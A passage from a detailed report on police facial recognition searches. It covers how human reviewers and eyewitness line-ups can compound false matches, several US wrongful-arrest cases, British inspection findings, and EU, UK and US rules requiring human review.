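| Same person, any support for "different people" | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| Same person, "strong support" or more for "same person" | 23.1% | 41.2% |

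In the 2018 experiment, examiners reported strong support about 26 times as often for true matches as for false ones. In the 2022 test, which had two levels above "strong", the ratio was about 7. Both ratios are far below 1,000, though the 26 is based on only four wrong answers.

The test organisers chose difficult pairs, and the 2022 test concentrated on faces photographed at different ages. A database search also picks out look-alikes, so difficult pairs are a better guide to its results than random pairs. Ratios reached 264 in tests by the US company Ideal Innovations (2023) and 506 in another provider's. All these figures pool many examiners, so the best individuals' ratios may be higher.

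### A second look at the same resemblance

When a reviewer accepts the machine's match, the investigator should again multiply the odds that it is correct, but by less than one might expect. The multiplier is the share of true matches the reviewer accepts divided by the share of the machine's false matches the reviewer accepts. In the strictest range, Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 67 percent of the true matches and 21 percent of the false ones, a ratio of 3.2, which would raise odds of 1 to 10 to about 1 to 3. These pairs were unusually hard, so a good examiner's acceptance should raise the odds more.

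Suppose the detective, who is as accurate as the volunteer, then looks at the photographs and agrees. If their errors were independent, the two acceptances together would multiply the odds that the match is correct by 3.2 × 3.2, or about 10. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the two acceptances multiply the odds by only 4.4, of which the detective contributes a factor of just 1.4.

The detective's errors are unlikely to be independent of the reviewer's, because both are responding to a resemblance that the search selected. An innocent man who ranks first among 19 million images does so because he looks like the person in the probe. Anyone who then says "that looks like him" is right, but is mostly repeating what the search found. A second look can still rule the candidate out, and it adds some information because, as Towler and colleagues found, people and algorithms don't always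 agree on which strangers look alike.

### The line-up built around a candidate

Police often show the candidate's photograph to an eyewitness, usually among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several wrongly arrested people, argues that the witness's identification is not independent evidence, even though the witness saw the crime and knows nothing about the search. ACLU (2024) told the US government that look-alikes returned by the software taint the human identifications that follow.

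In an ordinary line-up, an innocent suspect might be there because of his car or a grudge, and would look no more like the offender than the fillers do. A face search selects candidates who resemble the offender, so even a false match will look like him. In a lawsuit that Reason quotes, the ACLU adds that police choose fillers who look like the candidate, not the offender. The fillers therefore resemble the offender only indirectly, through their resemblance to the candidate. The ACLU of Florida concludes that a witness is more likely to pick the candidate even when he is innocent.

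Suppose, as an invented example, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a line-up half the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5 percent of the time, an identification has a likelihood ratio of 10. If they pick an innocent look-alike 25 percent of the time, the ratio is only 2. From starting odds of 1 to 10, the first ratio gives a 50 percent chance that the suspect is the culprit, and the second gives 17 percent. An investigator who uses the first ratio when the second applies will overestimate that chance threefold.

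The ACLU is a party to these disputes, and its argument does not establish how large the effect is. A witness who stood close to the offender may remember details that the camera missed, and if that witness does not pick the candidate, this is useful evidence in the candidate's favour. A shop employee who only watched the footage cannot add such details. But eyewitnesses make mistakes even in fair line-ups. *Man vs. Machine* (Bowen, 2022) cites Innocence Project figures in which mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 252 of 367 convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

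A second witness does not solve the problem. In the Jacksonville case, investigators showed a line-up to the car's buyer and his brother, and Reason could find no other investigative step. The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that extra steps like these make matters worse. That is plausible if they leave the original error uncorrected and make everyone more confident in it.

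### Facts that do not depend on the face

Time cards showed that the man in the Jacksonville case was at work when the seller handed over the stolen car. Suppose one guilty man in 500 would have such a record, perhaps because a colleague clocked in for him, and one innocent man in four would have one. The likelihood ratio is then 1/125. Even if the match and the line-ups had justified a 50 percent chance that he was the seller, the time cards would cut that chance to less than 1 percent.

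Independent records can also strengthen the case against a candidate. In the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gave the candidate a 1 percent chance of being the right man. Phone records might then place him in the car park at the time of the sale, as they would for 80 percent of guilty men but only one innocent man in 10,000. The likelihood ratio for the records is 8,000, which raises the probability to about 99 percent. The investigator can multiply the two ratios because looking like the seller doesn't make an innocent man more likely to have been in the car park.

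A weaker location record adds much less. If it only places the phone somewhere in the city, and half the people in the gallery live there, the likelihood ratio can't be much more than 2. Some apparent support adds nothing. For example, if the gallery consists of custody photographs, a previous arrest doesn't distinguish the candidate from anyone else the search could have returned.

### Leads and evidence of identification

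An investigative lead can be valuable even if it is probably wrong. If a list of 50 candidates has a 40 percent chance of including the right man, each candidate has on average less than a 1 percent chance of being him, but the police can check the whereabouts of 50 people instead of searching a whole population. Evidence of identification, however, has to support a conclusion about one person. *Automated face recognition in forensic science* therefore separates investigative from evaluative use, and reports that human experts do the comparisons meant for court because nobody has adequately validated automated systems for that purpose.

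Courts apply stricter rules to expert evidence than police apply to leads. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, US federal courts consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed and has a known error rate. Some states still follow the older *Frye* test, which requires that scientists in the field generally accept the method. Commercial face recognition is hard to examine under either test because the algorithms are proprietary. In continental Europe, the law generally does not bar such evidence, and judges decide how much weight to give it.

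In Britain, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Image Comparison and Interpretation Guidance* treats a specialist's opinion on images as expert evidence, though it describes the field as poorly regulated since its first use in UK courts. *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, also British guidance, separates facts from opinions. An operator who writes that a search returned a certain photograph is reporting a fact, but "these are the same man" is an opinion and needs a report that meets the rules for experts. The guidance also distinguishes between who a trace came from and what that person did. Showing that a man appears in a still from the shop does not prove that he hit anyone, unless the footage shows the blow.

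These safeguards mostly apply at trial, but the harm usually comes earlier. Police in the United States need only probable cause for an arrest, which is a much lower standard than proof of guilt. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would throw out an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. But in three wrongful arrests in Detroit, according to ACLU of Florida, police obtained warrants with only a false match and a line-up. Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* reports that the ACLU has told the Maryland State Police this combination is not enough. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* explains that Detroit's police have since agreed in a settlement not to hold line-ups based solely on a facial recognition lead, but a settlement does not bind other forces as a court ruling might.

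A case can also end in a guilty plea before any court tests the match. Nijeer Parks, whom police jailed after a misidentification, considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence, according to Garvie (2023). If he had, the lead would have produced a conviction without having to meet the standard for evidence.

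## What investigators do with a reviewed match

In four US cases, investigators did little to corroborate the match. They mostly looked at the face again or asked a witness to look at it, and police arrested someone who lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were working on a similar case and had their own facial recognition software. Their search of the photographs on the suspects' fake IDs led them to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). In Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), the West Fargo chief refers only to a potential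 suspect with "similar features" to hers. It is unclear whether anyone in West Fargo compared the faces before passing on her name.

Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run facial recognition on the surveillance pictures of the woman at the bank. Even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the fake ID. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, later pointed out that this is not necessarily the person who used it.

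Before the arrest, a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence photograph, and endorsed the match. But the detective already had her name and probably believed that the software had matched her to the same video. If so, the comparison would have seemed to confirm a match that the software had never made.

Fargo police signed an affidavit of probable cause, and prosecutors agreed the evidence was sufficient, as Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports. West Fargo's detectives, who had first found Lipps, decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

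Nobody had checked whether Lipps was in North Dakota. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. Fargo police say in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* that officers in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July 2025 for a probation violation, and that it is unclear how much of her detention there was due to that. She first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October. The detective did not learn that she was in the state until 5 December, and interviewed her only after her lawyer agreed on 19 December. She left jail on 24 December.

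Zibolski at first defended the investigation. In March 2026 he admitted that "there was steps we overlooked" (Prairie Public, *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026). He also barred his officers from using other departments' facial recognition systems and required a unit commander to approve each search. He apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps. His interim successor told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors might refile the charges. The police have therefore not cleared her, though her bank records are strong evidence that she was not the woman at the counter.

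A similar confusion led to an arrest in Jacksonville, Florida, that came to light later in 2026. A man on a dating app sent photographs to an undercover officer whom he took for a 13-year-old girl. Police ran the photographs through a face search and arrested a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* explains that the photographs did show the manager, but a sex offender had copied them from his Facebook page. The match was correct, and even a perfect reviewer would have accepted it, but the police wrongly assumed that the man in the photographs had sent them.

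### Kimberlee Williams and the name from an email list

In December 2019, someone impersonated a customer of SunTrust bank in Maryland and withdrew money from the customer's account. A bank investigator obtained pictures from the branch's security camera and sent one to Crimedex, a national email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

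ACLU (2026) reconstructed the investigation in a letter asking the Montgomery County police to apologise to Williams. The ACLU argues her side, but it supports its main points about the identification with quotes from bank and police documents.

The bank investigator told police in a memo that a comparison of arrest photographs with the surveillance stills had "resulted in the identification of Williams". A person had therefore compared the faces, but the memo did not include their name or method. It also omitted who ran the search, which picture they used and how many other candidates came up.

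In an April 2020 email, a Montgomery County detective wrote that he was "unsure how" the bank had identified Williams and that he would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out, apart from another look at the photographs. The detective who applied for the charges compared the stills with Williams's old arrest photographs and wrote that he had confirmed she was the suspect. He mentioned her 2017 arrest for writing bad cheques, but not the face search, and credited the bank's investigator with identifying her. A magistrate reading the application would have had no way of knowing that the bank's identification and the detective's confirmation both began with a search for look-alikes.

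The detectives could have checked whether Williams had any connection with Maryland. They had her criminal record, which listed a job in Oklahoma and earlier addresses in Ohio and Colorado. Facebook had recorded her location in Oklahoma during the relevant period. In one of the related frauds, the culprit had used a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the bank accounts. The ACLU found no record that police had looked into it.

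In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrant during a routine identity check. Williams spent six months in jail because two other Maryland counties had also charged her. All three prosecutions depended on the bank's one identification, so the number of cases did not strengthen the evidence against her. Prosecutors dropped every case before trial.

### Jalil Richardson and the two line-ups

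Police arrested Jalil Richardson in the Jacksonville stolen-car case. The car's buyer and the buyer's brother both picked him from line-ups. They viewed the line-ups at different times, and each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, according to a sheriff's office statement reported by Action News Jax. Half an hour face to face gives a much better view than a camera still, but both men picked the wrong person. A line-up built around a look-alike may have misled them.

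Reports differ on what the police searched. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job* describes a comparison of surveillance footage with Richardson's photograph. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a deputy used the footage and a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had shown the buyer. If the search used the picture on the card, the police faced the same problem as in Fargo. The published accounts also do not make clear whether anyone at the sheriff's office compared the faces before arranging the line-ups, so the match may not have been reviewed.

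Richardson's wife remembers an officer telling her that he had charged her husband because of the 85 percent match. The sheriff's office disputes this and says that officers relied on the two identifications "and other information", which it does not describe. It calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", a phrase that could easily mislead an investigator. The State Attorney's Office said the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, and a judge agreed.

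Richardson says nobody contacted him to find out whether he had been in Florida. Police sometimes avoid alerting a suspect who might run, but they can ask for work or phone records without speaking to the suspect. Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home in Charlotte, North Carolina, about an unrelated disturbance. His lawyer tried for months to present the timesheets that showed he had been at work. By the time prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, he had spent nearly three months in jail.

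### Robert Dillon and the evidence left out of the warrant

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Dillon's lawsuit, gives the most detailed account of the investigation. It presents only Dillon's side, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* reports that the city declined to comment on the litigation.

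An officer took two pictures with his phone, apparently of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the face search used these pictures or others just as poor. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and, according to the investigating officer's notes, reported "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers allege that the sergeant did not disclose how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, and that nobody else reviewed the result. It is not clear from the complaint whether the sergeant compared the faces himself.

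The investigating officer apparently did. Dillon recalls the officer telling him by phone that day that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. The footage may have been too poor to show a scar, but the lawyers say the officer never checked and left the call out of the case file.

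The lawyers also compare what the officer knew with what he told the judge:

| What the officer knew, according to the complaint | What the warrant application said |
|---|---|
| The restaurant's manager described the man as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| The manager was busy and did not see or hear all of the man's contact with the girl | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
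| Plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after | Nothing about the plate search |
| Dillon denied being there and described his scar | Nothing about the call |
| His department's policy treated face search results as "strictly investigative leads" | "A 93% match on facial features" |

The plate search was weak evidence in Dillon's favor, since he could have come in another car or passed no plate readers. The manager's description of the man as a regular customer was much stronger evidence, because Dillon was very unlikely to have been a regular there. She had picked Dillon from a line-up and written that she was "100%" sure, and her identification was valuable mainly because she had seen the man several times before. The officer used her identification but left out her description of him as a regular,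 which contradicted it.

Investigators did not pursue other leads. The man had not ordered at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or by phone, and McDonald's might have had his account details. If he was a regular customer, older footage might have shown him more clearly. No one showed photographs to the girl, the only person known to have spoken with him at length. The file has no entries for the six months before the officer requested the warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

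The Jacksonville Beach police responded that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to issue a warrant. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face database, said the officer had been wrong to base probable cause solely on the fact that Dillon appeared in the search results. The department's policy required officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination" but did not explain how to make one. An officer could easily have thought that a second look and a line-up were enough.

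### The count of known wrongful arrests

In April 2026, the ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests that followed false matches. By June it knew of at least 15, and it still gave the figure as 15 in its July complaint in Dillon's case. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. The Jacksonville dating-app arrest came to light after that count, and it may not belong on the list because the face match was correct.

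At least 15 people have been wrongfully arrested after a face search, but this count does not give an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many people US police have arrested after a face search and how many of them were innocent, and neither count exists. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 50,000 such arrests. The error rate is 0.03 percent if the 15 known cases are the only wrongful ones, and 3 percent if only one wrongful arrest in 100 becomes public. With 5,000 arrests, the two rates would be 0.3 and 30 percent, and the 15 known cases are consistent with all four rates.

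Many cases probably remain hidden. Police may leave the face search out of the charging papers, as they did with Williams, so a defendant may never learn of it. Public reports can also come long after the arrest. The complaint gives the month of the arrest and of the first public report for 12 of the 15 cases, and in half of those 12, the gap was at least 11 months. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, and Williams's took almost five. Most of the wrongful arrests from 2026 may therefore be missing from any count made that year.

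The known cases probably also overrepresent people who could prove where they were. Lipps, Williams, Richardson and Dillon all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. Someone who lived nearby and was home alone at the time would have a much weaker alibi, and might plead guilty or be convicted without anyone discovering the error.

The list also leaves out successful checks. If an investigator receives a false match, finds that the man was abroad and drops him as a suspect, there is no wrongful arrest to count. The cases show how investigators fail, but not how often they catch the errors that reviewers miss.

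### What British inspectors found

Britain has better figures on searches but not on their results. In November 2025 the home secretary asked HMICFRS to examine how police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images after an event. The inspectorate published its findings a year later, after reviewing forces' search numbers, policies, training and records. It did not examine live systems.

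Biometric Update reports that British law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year, up from about 250,000 in 2024. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often did not. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors also found that less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches, so many results go to people who may not know they need to corroborate them.

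Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. According to the inspectors, officers in a small number of cases relied so heavily on the technology that it "led to inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors give no rate, and they probably could not have calculated one from the forces' own figures, because many forces lacked the information to judge how searches contributed to their investigations. Big Brother Watch puts the findings more strongly, saying that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate. It cites two earlier British cases, one involving Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and the other a roofer from Harlesden in London, whose case went to court.

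The inspectorate could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had led to wrongful arrests, but the bias may still have done harm. To find out, inspectors would have to trace each wrongful arrest back to a search and its threshold, then work out whether a less biased algorithm would have returned the same person.

The inspectorate wants the national training for investigators to include guidance on these searches. This should help those who do not know the rule that a search result is only a lead, but the American cases suggest that knowing the rule is not enough. According to the ACLU, police in most of the known wrongful arrests had received a warning that stated it. In Williams's case, a detective recognised that the identification needed a separate check, but the case went ahead without one.

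### What database users know about the rule

The Home Office surveyed users of the Police National Database and published the results alongside the inspection. It received 779 responses, from 13 percent of eligible users. Nearly two thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this.

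These people have access to the database, so they should know the rules better than an investigator who only receives the result. If a third of them are uncertain, the share among investigators could well be higher, though the survey did not measure that.

The low response rate is a bigger problem than the sample size. If the 779 respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error on a figure of one third would be only about three percentage points. But users chose whether to answer, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject and better informed than the rest. People with a grievance about poor training may also have been more likely to reply. The training figure depends on memory too, so some respondents who recalled none may have forgotten a short course, which would still be worrying.

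### The benefits police claim

Police value these searches mainly because they produce a name quickly. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around 14 days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. The factsheet also describes the case of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. South Wales Police used facial recognition on CCTV images and arrested him within 48 hours. He was jailed for life in 2021.

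A case like that shows that a search can help catch a dangerous man, but successes chosen by the police do not show how often searches help. The comparison of 14 days with a few minutes is also incomplete, because a search can return a wrong name just as quickly, and the factsheet omits the number of wrong names and the time officers spent investigating them. The two groups of cases may also have differed, for example if officers used the software mainly when they had a clear picture.

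More recent official evidence is not much stronger. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* refers to discussions with officers and "many examples of successes". The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) describes how Cheshire Constabulary built the searches into its crime management system, and lists the practice as "untested". The inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology.

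HMICFRS considers the technology valuable when police use it appropriately, and suspects that some forces could get more out of it. Besides speed, HMICFRS points out that police who can search a database have less need to publish a suspect's picture in the media, which spares people who merely look like the suspect from being reported by their neighbours.

To measure the benefit, a force would have to compare similar crimes with and without a search, and follow each case to its outcome. It would need to count the correct identifications that officers would otherwise have missed, as well as the false leads, the hours spent on them and any wrongful arrests. The inspectorate has asked the National Police Chiefs' Council to decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must record about their searches.

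## Laws and rules that require human review

Legislators, courts and police forces mean different things when they require human review of a face match. Some rules require only that a person take part in the decision. Others require a competent reviewer, agreement between two people, or evidence that does not depend on the face. A police force can follow one of these rules and still make a mistake that another is meant to prevent.

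### A person must take part

The broadest rules come from data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation allows some exceptions, but for biometric data the only ones are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. Police work falls under a separate law, Directive 2016/680. Its Article 11 prohibits such decisions unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

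These rules would be easy to evade if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, therefore treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result. For a review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

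In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the rules on automated decisions might still apply when an officer relies heavily on a similarity score, even if he signs the form himself. But the case arose under the GDPR, not the police directive, so it does not settle the question for police.

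In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission says human review should be "meaningful and comprehensive", and that the reviewer should weigh the machine's result together with the material behind the original decision. The passage concerns software that checks finished human decisions for inconsistencies, so it suggests what the Commission expects of human review but does not set a test for face matches.

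An operator who works through 50 candidates and usually rejects them all is clearly involved in the decision. An officer's involvement is harder to assess with live alerts. Nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts are correct, so an officer who never looked at the faces would approve almost as many as a perfect reviewer. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that officers are approving alerts without checking them. A regulator could test this more reliably by planting false matches among the real ones.

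A rule that requires human review stops software from acting on false matches that nobody has looked at. This helps because even untrained people catch most of the false matches they see. But the rule doesn't prevent mistakes by a reviewer who looks carefully and is still fooled.

### The person must be competent

The EU's AI Act also regulates who the reviewer is. It classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The European Commission's page of examples, *Biometrics*, includes a search for a suspected burglar filmed by a private CCTV camera. A police search like those on the PND would be high-risk if an EU force ran it.

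In the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

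These duties address reviewers who misread a score or accept the machine's answer too readily. A screen that presents a similarity score as an "85 percent match" would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let reviewers interpret the output correctly. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve less. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, telling people how accurate a system was made little difference to how well they used it, so warning them not to rely on it too much may not help much either.

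Article 14 warns against accepting a system's mistakes but doesn't mention overruling its correct answers, which reduced volunteers' accuracy more in those experiments. The emphasis is reasonable for police searches, because accepting a false match may put an innocent person in jail, while overruling a correct one loses a lead.

The Act does not specify how competent a reviewer must be. Neither years of service nor a short-course certificate would demonstrate competence. Because the Act lists competence separately from training, a regulator could reasonably ask a deployer for its reviewers' test results, but neither article explicitly requires such tests.

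A 2020 Washington State law takes a similar approach. If a state or local agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must ensure "meaningful human review" by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision. The training must cover the software's limitations and how to interpret its output. This law, too, sets no standard for how accurately the reviewers must match faces.

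### Two people must agree

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Commission's examples include a stadium that compares CCTV images with a database after an incident. Before banning a man for fighting, the stadium would need two people to separately confirm that he was the man in the footage.

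The rule that two reviewers must both confirm a match protects against one reviewer's careless or unusual mistake. It gives less protection against a close look-alike who would fool both reviewers, and it increases missed matches because either reviewer can reject the right person.

How well it works also depends on what "separately" means. A recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Paragraph 5 does not expressly require the second person to judge without knowing the first person's answer. An operator could pick a face from the list, mark it "match" and send it to a colleague. Both would have looked at the faces separately, but the colleague's judgement would not be independent.

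The Act also lets legislators exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the need for a second reviewer, by providing in EU or national law that the requirement is disproportionate there. These are the settings where a wrong match can do the most harm. A country could exempt its police, while a broadcaster that uses software to identify politicians in its archive (another of the Commission's examples) would still need two people. The case for an exception is strongest at a live camera, where the person is walking away, and much weaker for a search at a desk days after the crime.

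Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that remote biometric identification excludes one-to-one verification, where a system's sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The category therefore does not cover a phone that recognises its owner or a border gate that compares a traveller with their passport, and the two-person rule does not apply when such a gate accepts an impostor.

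The Commission also excludes a camera that checks for banned fans at a stadium entrance, because people deliberately step in front of it. This legal boundary does not follow error rates, since the system still compares each face with a list of other people, and the risk of a false match grows with the length of the list, as in any other search.

### When the EU rules apply

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to these systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

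If a system is already on the market or in use on that date, the rules generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Osborne Clarke's copy. A police force that installs a system in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to comply.

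### The human check in *Bridges*

When Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in court, the force already required two people, including at least one police officer, to decide to act on a match before officers intervened. The court called this the "human failsafe".

The case ended with the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Bridges won on three of his five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a barristers' commentary. On one of them, the court decided that the human check was not enough to satisfy the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities.

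In *Bridges*, the court reasoned that checking individual matches does not discharge the duty, because the duty concerns the process a public body follows, not the outcome of a decision. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying someone, which is why courts warn juries about identification evidence. Research on face matching supports the judges' point about human error.

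*Bridges* concerned live recognition, but the equality duty also applies to other police searches. Under the court's reasoning, the visual checks that the Home Office cited as a safeguard against bias in PND searches could not have replaced an investigation of that bias, though the Home Office had commissioned one.

In *Bridges*, the court faulted the police force for relying on reviewers without finding out whether the software treats groups differently. Its reasoning on the human check does not limit how large a known difference may be or require a force to measure how often its reviewers are wrong.

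### Britain's planned law

British police use facial recognition under common law powers and a mix of equality, human rights and data protection laws. In its December 2025 consultation, the Home Office estimated that a resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and detailed local policies and assessments to understand the legal basis for live facial recognition on the high street.

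In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, the UK Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the watchdog will be able to pause deployments and police will have to show independent test results on bias by age, gender and race. The framework is to be part of a Police Reform Bill, with a new code of practice.

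The bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wants to know which safeguards will be in the law and which in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money (Biometric Update, *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*). Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached".

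This question matters for human review because any standards for reviewers would probably be in the code. None of the consultation's 17 questions was about how well operators should be able to compare faces. The consultation did suggest that rules against bias could cover how police operate the technology, which leaves room for such a standard.

Testing algorithms should reduce the number of false matches that reviewers receive. The consultation proposed that senior officers approve some uses, which could prevent unjustified searches. Neither measure would stop a reviewer from accepting a look-alike as a match.

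### Evidence beyond the match

Many rules forbid police to act on a match alone. Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which covers searches of recorded images, bars police from making any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, has a similar ban for live systems. Washington State does not allow a match to be the sole basis for probable cause.

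Article 26(10) also requires police to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person. But it exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. A search for the unknown man who hit a shop assistant would probably qualify for this exemption, even though this is the kind of search in which a false match can make an uninvolved person a suspect.

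The article's record-keeping rules may do more to reveal errors. Police must document every search in the case file and make the record available to regulators on request. A record like this might have revealed the face search that police left out of the application for charges against Kimberlee Williams. Article 26(10) does not itself give the suspect access to the file.

Western Australia has a similar rule for its live cameras. Under the police force's published policy, officers cannot arrest someone or use police powers on the basis of an alert alone, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. This suits live recognition because, if the person on the watchlist is wanted on a warrant, the officer only needs to find out whether the flagged person is the same one, which a name, document or fingerprint can often settle within minutes. The rule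 protects a wrongly flagged person from immediate arrest, but an officer who also thinks the faces match may still approach and question them.

When an offender is unknown, police can easily comply with a ban on using the match alone without obtaining any independent evidence. They can put the candidate in a line-up, and once a witness picks him, the match is no longer the only evidence. Jalil Richardson and Robert Dillon both went to jail after line-ups of this kind. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* describes a policy, first written in 2019, that barred Detroit officers from arresting someone on a match alone. In 2023 they still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and held her in a cell for 11 hours.

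In 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom the city's police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Eurasia Review reports that under the settlement, detectives may no longer hold a line-up based only on a face search, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the match and a line-up that followed from it. They must document reliable, independent evidence, and a supervisor must review the case.

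Under these rules, the officer investigating Dillon would have needed other evidence, such as a customer account or a number plate, before showing Dillon's photograph to the restaurant's manager. The settlement addresses line-ups built around a look-alike, which better reviewers cannot reliably prevent. It still leaves detectives and supervisors to decide what evidence counts as reliable and independent. They might accept an old arrest record or the fact that the candidate lives in the same city, though neither is strong evidence that he is the offender.

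Maryland's 2024 law is stricter than a simple ban on using the match alone but less strict than the Detroit settlement. A match can support probable cause only if police also have independently obtained evidence. Whether a line-up built around the match counts as such evidence is open to dispute.

| Rule | If police have only the match | If police have the match and a line-up built around it |
|---|---|---|
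| EU AI Act, Article 26(10) | No decision with an adverse legal effect | Not expressly excluded |
| Washington State | No probable cause | Not expressly excluded |
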